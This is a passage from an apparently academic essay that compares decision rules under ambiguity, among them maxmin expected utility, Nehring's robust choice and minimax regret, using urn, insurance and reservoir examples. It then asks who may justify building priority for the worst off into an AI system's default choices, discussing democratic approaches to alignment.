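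Another approach, from Epstein and Schneider, applies only when the set of beliefs is rich enough to prevent reversals. The set must include every combination of one belief's probability for the news with another belief's probabilities given that news. For the urn, the set would have to include a one-in-nine chance of red, although everyone knows the chance is one in three. In the insurance case, it would have to include a one-in-nine chance of a dry season, which Likelihood Pareto forbids because everyone puts the chance at one third.

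In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi says that an agent can't combine complete freedom in its attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that it always carries out. He drops the third. His agent anticipates its future choices and picks the best of the plans it will actually follow, so it never gives up a point for nothing. It may still avoid information, but Siniscalchi denies that it dislikes information as such. If it could commit to a plan, news would never make it worse off, because it could ignore the news. In his view, the agent weighs the benefit of learning against the benefit of being able to keep to its plan.

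Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this avoidance of evidence to a smoker throwing away cigarettes to avoid temptation. But unlike the smoker, who can't reason the craving away, an agent can change how it models uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has thought about their preferences and kept them isn't making a mistake. This is a fair defence of a person's attitudes, but it helps an AI developer less. The developer chooses the rule on other people's behalf, and has to explain why the system should have preferences that make it avoid evidence those people might need.

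Al-Najjar and Weinstein think caution makes sense when someone who knows more can manipulate the odds. People may avoid unknown urns because they have learned to distrust bets offered by others. An AI system should be similarly wary when an insurer that has seen the snow survey offers it cover. But this reason for caution doesn't apply to the weather itself, which doesn't respond to what the system chooses.

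### Robustness instead of the worst belief

Nehring agrees that aversion to ambiguity isn't fully rational, but he thinks the lack of a single justified probability is a real problem. He proposes choosing robustly, which means taking every reasonable belief into account rather than arbitrarily relying on one.

Nehring illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. Many rival gods may exist, and each rewards only its own followers. A secular life has a utility of −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life has a utility of 9 if the chosen god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. Each faith looks attractive on its own, but nothing favours one over another, so someone might as well choose at random. With 25 faiths, a random choice has an expected utility of −10.2 if some god exists and −1 if none does. A secular life is better in both cases. He concludes that choosing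 any one faith relies on a hope that the evidence doesn't support.

He similarly objects that maxmin expected utility can put all the weight on one extreme assessment. He tentatively proposes a rule that first removes acts that do worse than another act under every belief. For each extreme belief, it scores the best remaining act 1 and the worst 0, then chooses the act or lottery whose lowest score is highest. In the reservoir case, the rule removes SHARE because it does worse than LOWER under every belief. LOWER then scores 1 under the town's belief and 0 under the farmers', and HOLD scores the reverse, so the system tosses a coin between them.

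This treats the two forecasts evenly, but unlike minimax regret, it ignores how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Nehring answers that someone who finds this difference decisive can narrow the set of beliefs to reflect it. He also expects his rule to prove too simple.

Nehring's approach avoids the reversal with the urn. Before the news, "red or yellow" is better if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and "black or yellow" is better if there are more. He therefore leaves the two bets unranked, and after the news he leaves red and black unranked for the same reason. No preference is reversed, but the system still has to choose a bet.

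A robust choice can also change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses, as with minimax regret. Nehring accepts this because he thinks robustness is a property of choosing an act from a particular list, not of the act itself. He proves that if the ranking of acts must not depend on what else is on the list, and the planner favours hedging, then a few further conditions on consistency and symmetry lead to maxmin expected utility over the whole set of beliefs. He calls this a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity. The result gives some support to the premise about the worst belief, since an AI system that generates its own options shouldn't change its choice because it also thought of a bad one. But a planner who uses the average belief also avoids that problem, without the reversals. The case for maximin over averaging therefore depends on assuming that the planner should favour hedging.

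### Priority for the worst off

Someone could accept all the replies so far and still see no reason to put the worst off first. The veil of ignorance supports putting them first only if the person behind it is extremely cautious about who they might turn out to be. People also disagree about how much priority the worst off should get, which raises the question of who may build an answer into the system.

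Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that knowing which values are correct could justify imposing them through an AI system. Developers lack that justification because reasonable people disagree about values. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to provide a political justification instead by giving everyone affected a say. OpenAI raised a related concern in its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, saying that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI in the position of settling moral questions very broadly.

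A defender of maximin can reply that every default includes a view about whose interests count and by how much, so adding up utilities with equal weights is no more neutral than protecting the worst off. This is right, but it means only that the developer has to justify whichever rule it chooses.

Letting the stakeholders choose the rule doesn't guarantee that the worst off will get priority. If residents outnumber farmers nine to one, most voters will do best under LOWER, so they may vote for a rule that adds up everyone's utility. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor democratic input will be enough alone, and suggest combining them with institutional safeguards. At the reservoir, for example, the groups could vote on the default after an independent body sets a minimum water supply for the farmers.
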